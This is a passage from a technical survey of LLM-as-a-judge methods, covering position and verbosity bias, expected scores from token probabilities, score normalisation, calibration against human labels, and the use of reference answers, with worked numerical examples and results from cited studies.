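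*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* gives cleaner evidence because it varies the answers instead. In its easier set, six models of different ability answer each question. In its harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes all six answers. From the easier set to the harder one, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 7.2% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and from 14.3% to 43.6% with GPT-5-Chat. The harder set resembles reinforcement learning, where the judge compares several answers from one policy. On such answers, the tie rule would turn a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons into ties.

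Human graders were also inconsistent, on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. But different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as any position bias.

In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, the same paper reports inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. It presents these as position bias, but they also include random flips in the verdict, and a change from a win to a tie counts as inconsistent. Such noise alone can produce a rate of at most 66.7%, reached when a judge picks A, B or a tie with equal probability regardless of order. Llama's rate exceeds that limit, so position must have affected its verdicts. The other two rates don't show how much was bias and how much was noise.

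Norman and colleagues help separate position bias from noise in more recent judges. On MT-Bench, flip rates ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so position caused nearly all of its flips. MiniMax-M2.7 flipped almost as often, at 18.1%, but noise probably explains more of its flips, because it had the lowest reliability of the 17 judges tested, 0.888, and favored neither position much overall. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where possible, so flip rates might differ in normal use.

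Correcting for position does not always bring a judge much closer to human grades. *LCES* (2025) scored student essays by comparing them in pairs, and measured agreement with human grades using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. On one set, Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts when the essays were swapped, but correcting for position raised its agreement only from 0.510 to 0.536. GPT-4o-mini's agreement on the same set fell from 0.664 to 0.658.

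### Position bias among the score options of a rubric

A judge that scores one answer at a time has no second answer to swap, but the order in which its rubric lists the scores can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied rubrics that describe what each score from 1 to 5 means. Choosing a score from such a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour options near the top or bottom.

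Their fix, balanced permutation, generalises the order swap. The evaluator runs the judge ten times, listing the five score descriptions in each rotation of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and each rotation of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, then averages the results. Each score appears in each position twice, so a constant preference for a position helps every score equally.

A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time across these orderings. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the average effect of position at 99% of its original size. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%.

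Xu and colleagues then compared ten balanced orderings with ten random orderings and with ten runs in the usual order. They tested six judges on two datasets with human ratings, which gave 12 comparisons. Balanced orderings gave detectably higher correlations with the ratings than the usual order in eight of the 12, by up to 0.083. They were rarely distinguishable from random orderings. Three balanced orderings gave about 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. A few random orderings are therefore a reasonable choice in practice.

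Some of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than from removing bias. Changing the order makes the scores vary even at temperature 0, so averaging them breaks ties, as repeated sampling does at higher temperatures.

The order can affect which answer wins even when correlations barely change. Switching from the usual order to balanced orderings changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This matters when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a model.

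When one prompt covers several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, their order can also shift the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.80 on the five-point scale. Permuting the score options doesn't correct this, so the evaluator needs to permute the criteria too.

### Biases that travel with the answer

An order swap cannot remove verbosity bias, style bias or self-preference, because these depend on the answer itself, not its position. We can write d as q + s, where q is the judge's response to quality and s is the amount it adds for answer A's length, formatting or origin. The two orders give q + s + b and q + s − b, and their mean is q + s, which still includes all of s.

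Suppose A is the worse answer, with q = −0.3, but its formatting adds s = 0.6. Then d is 0.3, as in the first example, and averaging again favours A, this time wrongly. Dropping inconsistent pairs does not help, since A would still win 65% of the remaining double judgments. If the formatting bonus were larger than the position bias and the quality gap combined, the judge would choose A in both orders, and the wrong verdict would pass the consistency check.

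## Scores from token probabilities, and normalising them

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When a judge is about to write its score, these probabilities show how likely each possible score is. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5. For answer A, it gives probability 0.18 to "3", 0.45 to "4" and 0.27 to "5". The remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that are not scores, such as a line break. The evaluator divides each score's probability by 0.90, the total for all valid scores, so that the results add up to 1. The expected score is the sum of each score times its renormalised probability:

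Answer A: 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.10

Answer B: 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.85

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so a judge at temperature 0 would score them equally, but A has the higher expected score. Without renormalising, A's expected score would be only 3.69, which would be below B's if all of B's probability were on valid scores.

The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no". Two answers scoring 0.55 and 0.95 would both pass, but the second would rank higher.

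Interfaces usually return the logarithms of the probabilities. *AXIS* (2025), a system for explaining anomalies in time series, exponentiates these logarithms and divides each result by the sum of the results, which is correct. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) exponentiates the probabilities themselves. This gives weight even to scores with zero probability, and it would turn scores of 4.10 and 3.85 into 3.22 and 3.16.

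### G-Eval and the problem of ties

The method comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. They noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated a judge's scores. Judges also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many answers tied.

On a set of news summaries with human ratings, expected scores raised the average rank correlation with those ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, the stronger judge. They lowered GPT-4's Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argue that the many ties among whole-number scores inflate tau.

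*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the mean of the judge's distribution (the expected score) with its mode (the most likely score) for GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges scored answers separately, scored two answers in one prompt, or picked the better of two, with and without writing a short explanation first. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set.

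When judges scored answers separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, using the mean of the score distribution instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ties explain almost all of the gain. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the means picked the better answer 72% of the time, which adds about 3.7 points. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean therefore helps mainly by separating answers that the mode ties, and does little to correct wrong verdicts.

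A finer scale does not eliminate ties if the evaluator still uses the mode. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied on 20% of pairs. Judges favour round numbers. In one setting, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each neighbouring number.

Probabilities also help after an order swap. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose A, B or a tie, combining its two final verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

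Expected scores also agree better with a judge's own pairwise verdicts. Wang, Song and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its pairwise verdicts on 23.3% of pairs when it gave whole-number scores. The rate fell to 15.8% with scores computed in the style of G-Eval and to 14.9% with their own version, which also uses a 100-point scale. Part of this fall comes from the measure, which counts tied scores as a conflict whenever the judge picks a winner in the pairwise comparison.

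### Why reasoning first can make the score worse

Asking a judge to write an explanation before scoring often reduces the benefit of using the mean. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases across the two scoring formats. For Llama 3.1 8B, scoring single answers on RewardBench, an explanation lowered the accuracy of the mean from 79.3% to 72.7%. The accuracy of the mode fell less, from 72.2% to 69.6%.

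This is probably because an explanation commits the judge to one assessment of the answer. GPT-4o's score distributions on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one.

*G-VEval* (2024), a method for judging image captions, expresses the probability of a score as an average over all the explanations the judge might write. Suppose the judge notices an error in half of these explanations and gives a score near 3, but misses it in the other half and gives a score near 5. The expected score is about 4. But once the judge has written one explanation, the probabilities of the score tokens depend on it, so the mean score calculated from them is near 3 or near 5. This mean approximates the expected score well only if different explanations lead to similar means.

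An evaluator can sample several explanations and average the resulting expected scores. The comparison above used only one explanation per judgment, so it doesn't show whether several would make reasoning worthwhile. Reasoning did help the smaller models choose directly between two answers. Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, reached 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without one. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models with built-in reasoning may behave differently.

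### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some interfaces return only text. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, reports that GPT-4o's interface gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but that those of Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that also read images, obtained the top 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score not among them. When the judge wrote an explanation first, the researchers also had to separate the final score from other digits, as in "Step 2". They looked for the digit after "Score:" or a similar label, and a manual check of 300 outputs found no mistakes.

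Twenty tokens are usually enough for a five-point scale, but not always for a longer one. On the 99-point scale, the score tokens returned for GPT-4o covered only 88% to 90% of the probability when it gave no explanation. Renormalising assumes that the missing part has the same average score as the rest, but skipping this step is riskier. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 100, prints the formula without renormalisation. If 10% of the probability were missing, that formula would turn a score of 80 into 72.

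If the interface gives no token probabilities, an evaluator can estimate the expected score by running the judge repeatedly at temperature 1 and averaging the scores. A lower temperature would give the most likely score too much weight. Liu and colleagues used 20 samples for GPT-4, whose interface did not return token probabilities at the time, and *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also used 20.

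Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. In the opening example, the individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.16. Answer B would get a higher average than A about 11% of the time, and reducing that to 2% would take about 60 samples per answer. But if the judge writes a new explanation each time, sampling also averages over the explanations, whereas the token probabilities from one call reflect only one explanation.

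### Normalising scores without human labels

Scores from different judges, prompts or questions may not be comparable. An evaluator can adjust them without human labels, but each adjustment removes information that may matter.

| Adjustment | Difference it removes | Difference it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise per judge | How lenient each judge is and how widely it spreads its scores | Real quality differences between sets graded by different judges |
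| Subtract a baseline score | A prompt's general lean toward high or low scores | The original meaning of each point on the scale |
| Rescale within a prompt | How strictly the judge treats each question | Whether the answers were all good or all bad |

Standardising means subtracting a judge's average score from each of its scores and dividing by their standard deviation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges' average scores on one set of essays differed by up to 219 points, equivalent to more than a 40-point step on each of five criteria. Yet every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because leniency doesn't affect correlation. Standardising would remove the gap between the averages, though only human labels could show which judge's level was right. Standardising is safe only when the judges grade the same or comparable answers. If one judge grades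 strong essays and another grades weak ones, both sets end up with an average of zero, which hides the difference in quality.

When every judge grades every answer, standardising scores may not change the ranking, because a lenient judge raises every model's total by about the same amount. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models graded one another's answers, and standardising their scores left the ranking on 257 questions unchanged. Standardising matters more when the judges' scores differ in spread, because the judge with the widest spread otherwise has the most influence on the average.

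The evaluator can get a baseline by giving the judge an input with no content, such as "N/A" in place of the answer. Subtracting the expected score for this input shifts every score under the same prompt equally, so their order stays the same. Contextual calibration instead divides the probability of each score by the probability of that score for the "N/A" input, then renormalises. If "N/A" gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, this would reduce the judge's general preference for 4, moving answer A from 4.10 to 4.15 and answer B from 3.85 to 3.79.

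But "N/A" may not be a neutral input. A judge could rightly give an empty answer the lowest score, and correcting for that would make low scores less likely for bad answers too. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) instead asks the judge for random numbers on the scoring scale, then reduces the probabilities of the numbers the judge favours and raises those of the others.

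Asato and colleagues tested both methods on five open judges. For the coherence of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.344 to 0.368 with the "N/A" baseline and to 0.380 with random numbers, when the prompt also described the grading task. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, it rose from 0.130 to 0.156 with "N/A" but only to 0.138 with random numbers. Most of the judges overused 3 on the helpfulness scale, which ran from 0 to 4, but they did not favour 3 as a random number, so the random-number correction made 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues also used labelled examples to set the strength of their correction, so their method still relied on some human labels.

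Rescaling within a prompt uses only the scores of answers to the same question. GRPO's advantage formula does this and, like other versions, tends to magnify trivial differences. Rescaling also removes the absolute level of the scores, which a training method needs if it accepts only answers above a fixed threshold.

Converting different scales to a common range is a milder adjustment. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) converts all scores to a range from 0 to 100 while preserving their relative positions. This changes the units, but a judge that avoids the ends of its original scale will still avoid the ends of the new one.

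### A finer score with the same bias

Taking the expected score does not remove a bias that shifts the judge's probabilities. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and without formatting the judge would give both probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. Bullet points in answer A shift its probabilities to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The expected scores are 4.10 for A and 3.85 for B, so A wins because of its formatting. The most likely score is still 4 for both answers, so using it would have correctly produced a tie.

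Normalising doesn't solve this. Standardising each judge's scores changes the units of the 0.25-point gap but keeps A ahead. The "N/A" baseline contains no bullet points, so it cannot measure their effect. Rescaling scores within the prompt can make the gap larger.

Liu and colleagues found signs of such a bias in their own method. GPT-4's expected scores were higher on average for GPT-3.5's summaries than for human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human-written summary. These human preferences are a weak standard, because the annotators' agreement was close to chance.

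A training experiment suggests that finer scores may also pass a judge's preference for length on to the model being trained. Wang, Song and colleagues used a judge to pick pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Replacing whole-number scores out of 5 with expected scores on a 100-point scale raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 24.2%. The win rate adjusted for answer length rose less, from 19.1% to 20.5%, so longer answers may explain part of the improvement.

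## Calibrating a judge against human labels

Normalising scores without labels can put judges on a common scale, but it cannot show whether the scores are right. An evaluator can check this only with a sample that people have also labelled, and can then adjust the judge's scores to match the human labels.

Suppose a judge gives a probability f that people will prefer the first of two answers. The judge is calibrated if, for every value v that it gives,

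P(people prefer the first answer | f = v) = v

If a judge is well calibrated, people prefer the first answer in about 70% of the comparisons where the judge gives that answer a 0.70 probability of being preferred. With a limited sample, the evaluator groups nearby probabilities into bands, such as 0.65 to 0.75, and checks whether the average probability in each band matches the share of comparisons in which people preferred the first answer.

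A judge can pass this check and still be biased. The table shows 200 comparisons where the judge gives 0.70.

| The first answer is | Comparisons | Judge's probability | Times people preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 100 | 0.70 | 60 |
| The shorter one | 100 | 0.70 | 80 |
| Either | 200 | 0.70 | 140 |

The judge is calibrated overall, because 140 out of 200 is 70%. But its probability is 10 points too high for longer answers and 10 points too low for shorter ones, and the two errors cancel in the total.

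### Fitting a curve to labelled comparisons

The simplest correction fits one curve from the judge's probabilities to the rates at which people agree. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve with two parameters:

f′ = σ(a × logit(f) + b)

Here logit(f) is the log-odds of f, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Setting a below 1 makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme, while b corrects a general lean toward the first or second answer. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. It can fit more curve shapes but usually needs more labels.

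Neither curve can fix the judge in the table, because each gives every 0.70 the same corrected value. The evaluator can separate the two rows by adding the difference in length to the logistic model as another input. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with length and formatting on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with human labels. In one adversarial subset, the better answer was longer in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40%. The correction raised its agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, agreement fell only from 94% to 93%.

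A rule that always chose the shorter answer would have scored about 87% on the adversarial subset, so the first result is less impressive than it looks. The gain shows that length predicts the label there, but not that the corrected judge recognises quality any better.

### Multicalibration: every group at once

Multicalibration requires the average error to be small in every listed group, not just across the whole sample. The groups might include comparisons where the first answer is longer, comparisons where only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, and combinations of the two. For each group g and each band of probabilities I, the requirement is

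|E[(y − f) × 1(the comparison is in g and f is in I)]| ≤ α τ_g

Here y is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise. The indicator 1(…) is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and α sets the tolerance. The scale τ_g allows for sampling noise, and its square is the average of f(1 − f) over all comparisons, counting those outside the group as 0.

A standard algorithm finds a group and band where the average error is too large, shifts the probabilities there, and repeats. In the table, it would lower 0.70 to 0.60 for longer answers and raise it to 0.80 for shorter ones. A shift can worsen calibration in an overlapping group, so the algorithm has to keep checking every group. Still, shifting a group's probabilities by its average error d reduces the mean squared error in that group by d².

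Calibration protects rare groups less. Other things being equal, a group with 1% of the comparisons can keep an average error five times as large as that of a group with 25%.

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea without requiring the evaluator to list the groups. Its method, CaLLM, runs the judge once per comparison and asks it to state its confidence. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and CaLLM compresses the difference between the two vectors to between 4 and 32 numbers. Decision trees then search these numbers and the judge's confidence for regions where the confidence is systematically wrong, and correct it there.

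The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. CaLLM learned from four fifths of each dataset, about 570 to 59,000 labels depending on the dataset, and corrected the judge on the remaining fifth. The verbosity error in the table is the largest accumulated gap between the judge's probabilities and human preferences within any length group, on the paper's percentage scale.

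| Dataset | Labelled comparisons | Verbosity error, before → after | Accuracy: raw judge | Accuracy: Platt scaling | Accuracy: CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,900 | 22.5 → 5.6 | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 79% | 80% | 81% |

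CaLLM's reduction in error varied between datasets, with a median of about 64% for position error, 60% for verbosity and 46% for self-preference. Telling CaLLM which answer was longer cut the verbosity error by another 32% on average. With only 709 comparisons, however, CaLLM had little effect. On RewardBench, a plain order swap left less position error than CaLLM did, unless CaLLM also received the position groups.

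Platt scaling raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 4.6 for CaLLM. On log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, it achieved about two thirds of CaLLM's improvement. Fitting a single curve, as Platt scaling does, can therefore fix much of a judge's overconfidence while correcting few of its verdicts.

### When better calibration also means better accuracy

Correcting the judge in the first table would not change its accuracy. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80 both make the first answer the winner, so every verdict would stay the same. Accuracy can change only if the correction moves a probability across 0.5.

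Suppose CaLLM reverses 100 verdicts and gives the new ones an average probability of 0.60. If its probabilities are right, 60 of the new verdicts are correct, where only 40 of the old ones were, a net gain of 20. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves a general version of this:

gain in accuracy ≥ share of verdicts reversed × average of |2f′ − 1| on them − 2α(τ₁ + τ₂)

The last term covers the remaining miscalibration. The scale τ₁ applies to comparisons where the original judge chose the first answer, and τ₂ to those where it chose the second. The proof requires calibration within both groups. Accuracy must rise if CaLLM reverses many verdicts by wide margins, but the proof may not guarantee any improvement if the new probabilities are only just past 0.5.

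Accuracy here means agreement with the labels. If the labellers prefer long answers regardless of content, a calibrated judge will reproduce that preference.

### Ranking models with few human labels

CaLLM needs thousands of labels to work well. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use fewer because they correct a ranking of models instead of individual verdicts. Their method gives each answering model a score, so that the log-odds of model i beating model j are s_i − s_j. It has three steps:

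1. For each judge, fit the models' scores together with an offset for position.
2. Combine the judges' scores into one consensus ranking.
3. Use human comparisons to decide how far apart the consensus scores should be.

Scoring 20 models from human comparisons alone would require estimating 19 score differences, whereas DIAL's last step estimates only one number, the scale of the consensus.

Cai and colleagues derive when this trade is worthwhile. With N models and n human comparisons, fitting the scores to human data alone gives an expected excess log loss of about (N − 1)/(2n). Using the consensus gives about 1/(2n) + Δ, where Δ is the loss that remains because the consensus doesn't match human preferences. The consensus is therefore better when Δ is below (N − 2)/(2n). For 20 models, that limit falls from 0.011 with 800 human comparisons to 0.003 with 3,200, so smaller disagreements between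 judges and people become worth correcting as labels accumulate.

An adaptive version of DIAL lets the human data change the consensus as well. It sets how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, showing every pair in both orders. On Chatbot Arena, DIAL ranked the 20 models well even with small human samples. Below 800 human comparisons, the human-only method sometimes failed to produce finite scores, which can happen when a model wins or loses every comparison in the sample. Above that point, DIAL did little better than a simpler method that fits an isotonic curve to the judges' consensus. Their Kendall's tau differed by at most 0.013, and the simpler method was slightly better with 3,200 comparisons.

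DIAL removes a constant preference for a position, but it has no separate term for length or formatting. If all the judges favour models that write long answers, that preference becomes part of the consensus, and changing the scale cannot remove it. Only the adaptive version can correct it, and it needs enough human data to do so.

### If longer answers are also better

It would be cheaper to estimate verbosity bias from the judge's verdicts and subtract it, with no labels at all. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible without a further assumption. They model the log-odds that answer a, shown first, beats answer b as

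θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias toward elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first position. Now add any amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c. The changes cancel, and every predicted verdict stays the same.

Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one with log-odds of 0.8, leaving position aside. Three explanations fit equally well:

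| Real lead in quality | Bias toward elaboration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the elaborate answer is actually worse. The verdicts are enough to estimate the total, θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, but not to separate θ from cx. They are also enough to estimate κ, because an order swap changes an answer's position without changing its quality.

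More data doesn't help. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, and the verdicts still contained no information about c in any of the 48 sets of answers.

Statistical software will nevertheless return a value for c if the evaluator supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. The usual prior treats quality and elaboration as unrelated, so the statistical model counts any link between elaboration and winning as bias. This works when the assumption is true. For example, on factual answers written so that elaboration was unrelated to correctness, the correction helped Llama 3.1 8B find 82% of the five best answers, up from 50%. Order swaps did not help on this test because they don't remove verbosity bias.

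The same correction made results worse when longer texts tended to be better. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, it reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

Agreement among judges doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network, without human labels, to pull ten judges' ratings toward their average. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method can remove a bias that only some judges have, such as favouring their own answers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce one that most judges share, such as verbosity bias.

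### Two ways to supply the missing information

Xu and colleagues propose using a few trusted labels, called anchors, to test whether the correction helps. They apply the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. With ten or more anchors, the test never wrongly switched the correction on in 6,000 trials. But the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the test could still make this error on as many as 6% of sets.

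The test is too conservative. With 40 anchors, it turned the correction on in only 59% of the trials where the correction would have helped. The anchors can come from people or from a stronger judge, but a stronger judge that shares the bias would make the bias look like quality.

The other solution is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer, one terse and one elaborate. The evaluator writes both with the same content, and the model assigns them the same θ. Quality therefore cancels, and the log-odds that the judge prefers the elaborate version are c + κ when that version comes first. Since κ is known from order swaps, the evaluator can estimate c from the verdicts. With only eight pairs of versions, the best value of c within a range of two units made the observed verdicts about 49,000 times more probable than the worst value.

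This design requires control over how the answers are written, so it suits a test of the judge better than a leaderboard of finished answers. It also assumes that elaboration adds no value. The resulting c measures the judge's response to that kind of elaboration and may not apply to answers that are long for other reasons.

### How many labels a judge can save

Even with human labels, a judge can help only to a limited extent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right from a few human labels and many judge verdicts. One method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled ones. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, and on 200 labelled answers it passes 82% while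 people pass 76%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on the labelled answers, so the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%.

With the best weighting, n human labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that this number is at most 2n when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

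Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are also right on 90. In the best case, the judge fails all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Half of its fail verdicts are then wrong, and this holds however its ten errors are split between wrong passes and wrong fails. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44, so 200 human labels give as precise an estimate as 360 would without the judge.

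The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The human labels are correct, and cover a random sample of the same kind of answers that the judge grades.
- Both the true scores and the judge's scores are pass or fail, though a slightly weaker result holds for graded judge scores.
- The estimate must be unbiased, whatever errors the judge makes.

DIAL can save more labels because it drops the last requirement. It assumes that human preferences follow the judges' consensus, and its estimate may be wrong if they don't.

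In experiments on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The judges date from 2024, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model being evaluated, so it also applies to newer pairs of similar ability. It does not apply where grading is easier than answering and the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates.

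### Why a correction can fail on the next model

A correction fitted to one set of answers may not work on another, because the judge's errors depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge passes 62.5% of its answers, so the fitted correction is to subtract 12.5 points. If the next model is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 88.5% of its answers. Subtracting 12.5 points gives 76%, which is 14 points too low, even though the judge's two pass rates have not changed.

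Calculating accuracy from the judge's pass rates on right and wrong answers gives the correct result in this case, (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90. But a stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the judge passes half of the new model's wrong answers instead of 30%, the same formula gives 93% when the true accuracy is still 90%.

Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a judge answers two-choice questions itself and marks other models correct when their answers match its own. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong. It therefore ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy.

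The CaLLM experiments don't test for this kind of failure. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data, but answers from the same model could appear in both. The embeddings may contain information about which model wrote an answer, so part of the gain in accuracy could come from learning which models usually win, and that would help little with a new model.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the policy's answers keep changing during training. An evaluator can guard against this by labelling a fresh sample of answers from each new model, or from the policy at intervals, and refitting the correction.

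## Giving the judge a reference answer

An evaluator can use the same reference answer to grade every model's answer to a question, whereas a correction fitted to one model's answers may not suit the next model. The evaluator adds the reference answer to the judge's prompt, usually with an instruction to treat it as correct, and asks the judge whether the answer being graded agrees with it.

A reference answer lets the judge grade by comparing two texts, so it doesn't have to work out or recognise the right answer itself. Suppose a judge can solve 70% of the questions in a test, and grades 95% of answers correctly on those questions and 55% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 55% = 83%. If correct references let it grade every question as well as the ones it can solve, its accuracy rises to 95%, and the whole gain comes from the questions it can't solve.

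Evaluators use four kinds of reference:

- **Human reference:** someone who knows the subject writes the answer.
- **Stronger model's reference:** a more capable model writes it, which is cheaper but less reliable on hard questions.
- **Judge's own reference:** the judge answers the question before it sees the answers it will grade.
- **Evidence:** the judge receives a source document or retrieved passages. It has no answer to match, so it must find the relevant part and check each claim against it.

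### The mathematics test of 2023

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could solve an elementary math problem when asked separately, yet accepted a wrong solution when grading. They tested three prompts on ten math questions, with answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and they counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

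| Prompt | Failures in 20 judgments |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 |
| Solve the problem step by step, then grade | 6 |
| Grade with GPT-4's own separate answer as the reference | 3 |

Solving the problem first did not always help, because GPT-4 often copied a mistake from the answers in front of it. Writing the reference in a separate call prevented this. GPT-4 could produce everything in the reference itself, so the gain came from producing it without seeing the answers. With only ten questions, the difference between six failures and three could easily be due to chance.

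*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) applies the same idea to tool calls, where a model fills in values, such as a date, for another program to use. A separate model works out the expected value from the full history before seeing the candidate value, and the judge receives that expected value as a reference. This made all six judges better at scoring correct values above incorrect ones. In one test, references from Qwen3-8B helped the larger Qwen3.8-27B. The judges were specialised scoring models and open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so stronger judges may gain less.

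### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that writes its own reference answer is limited by what it knows. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limit in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

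The table gives Cohen's kappa between four of the judges and the annotators, for choosing the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
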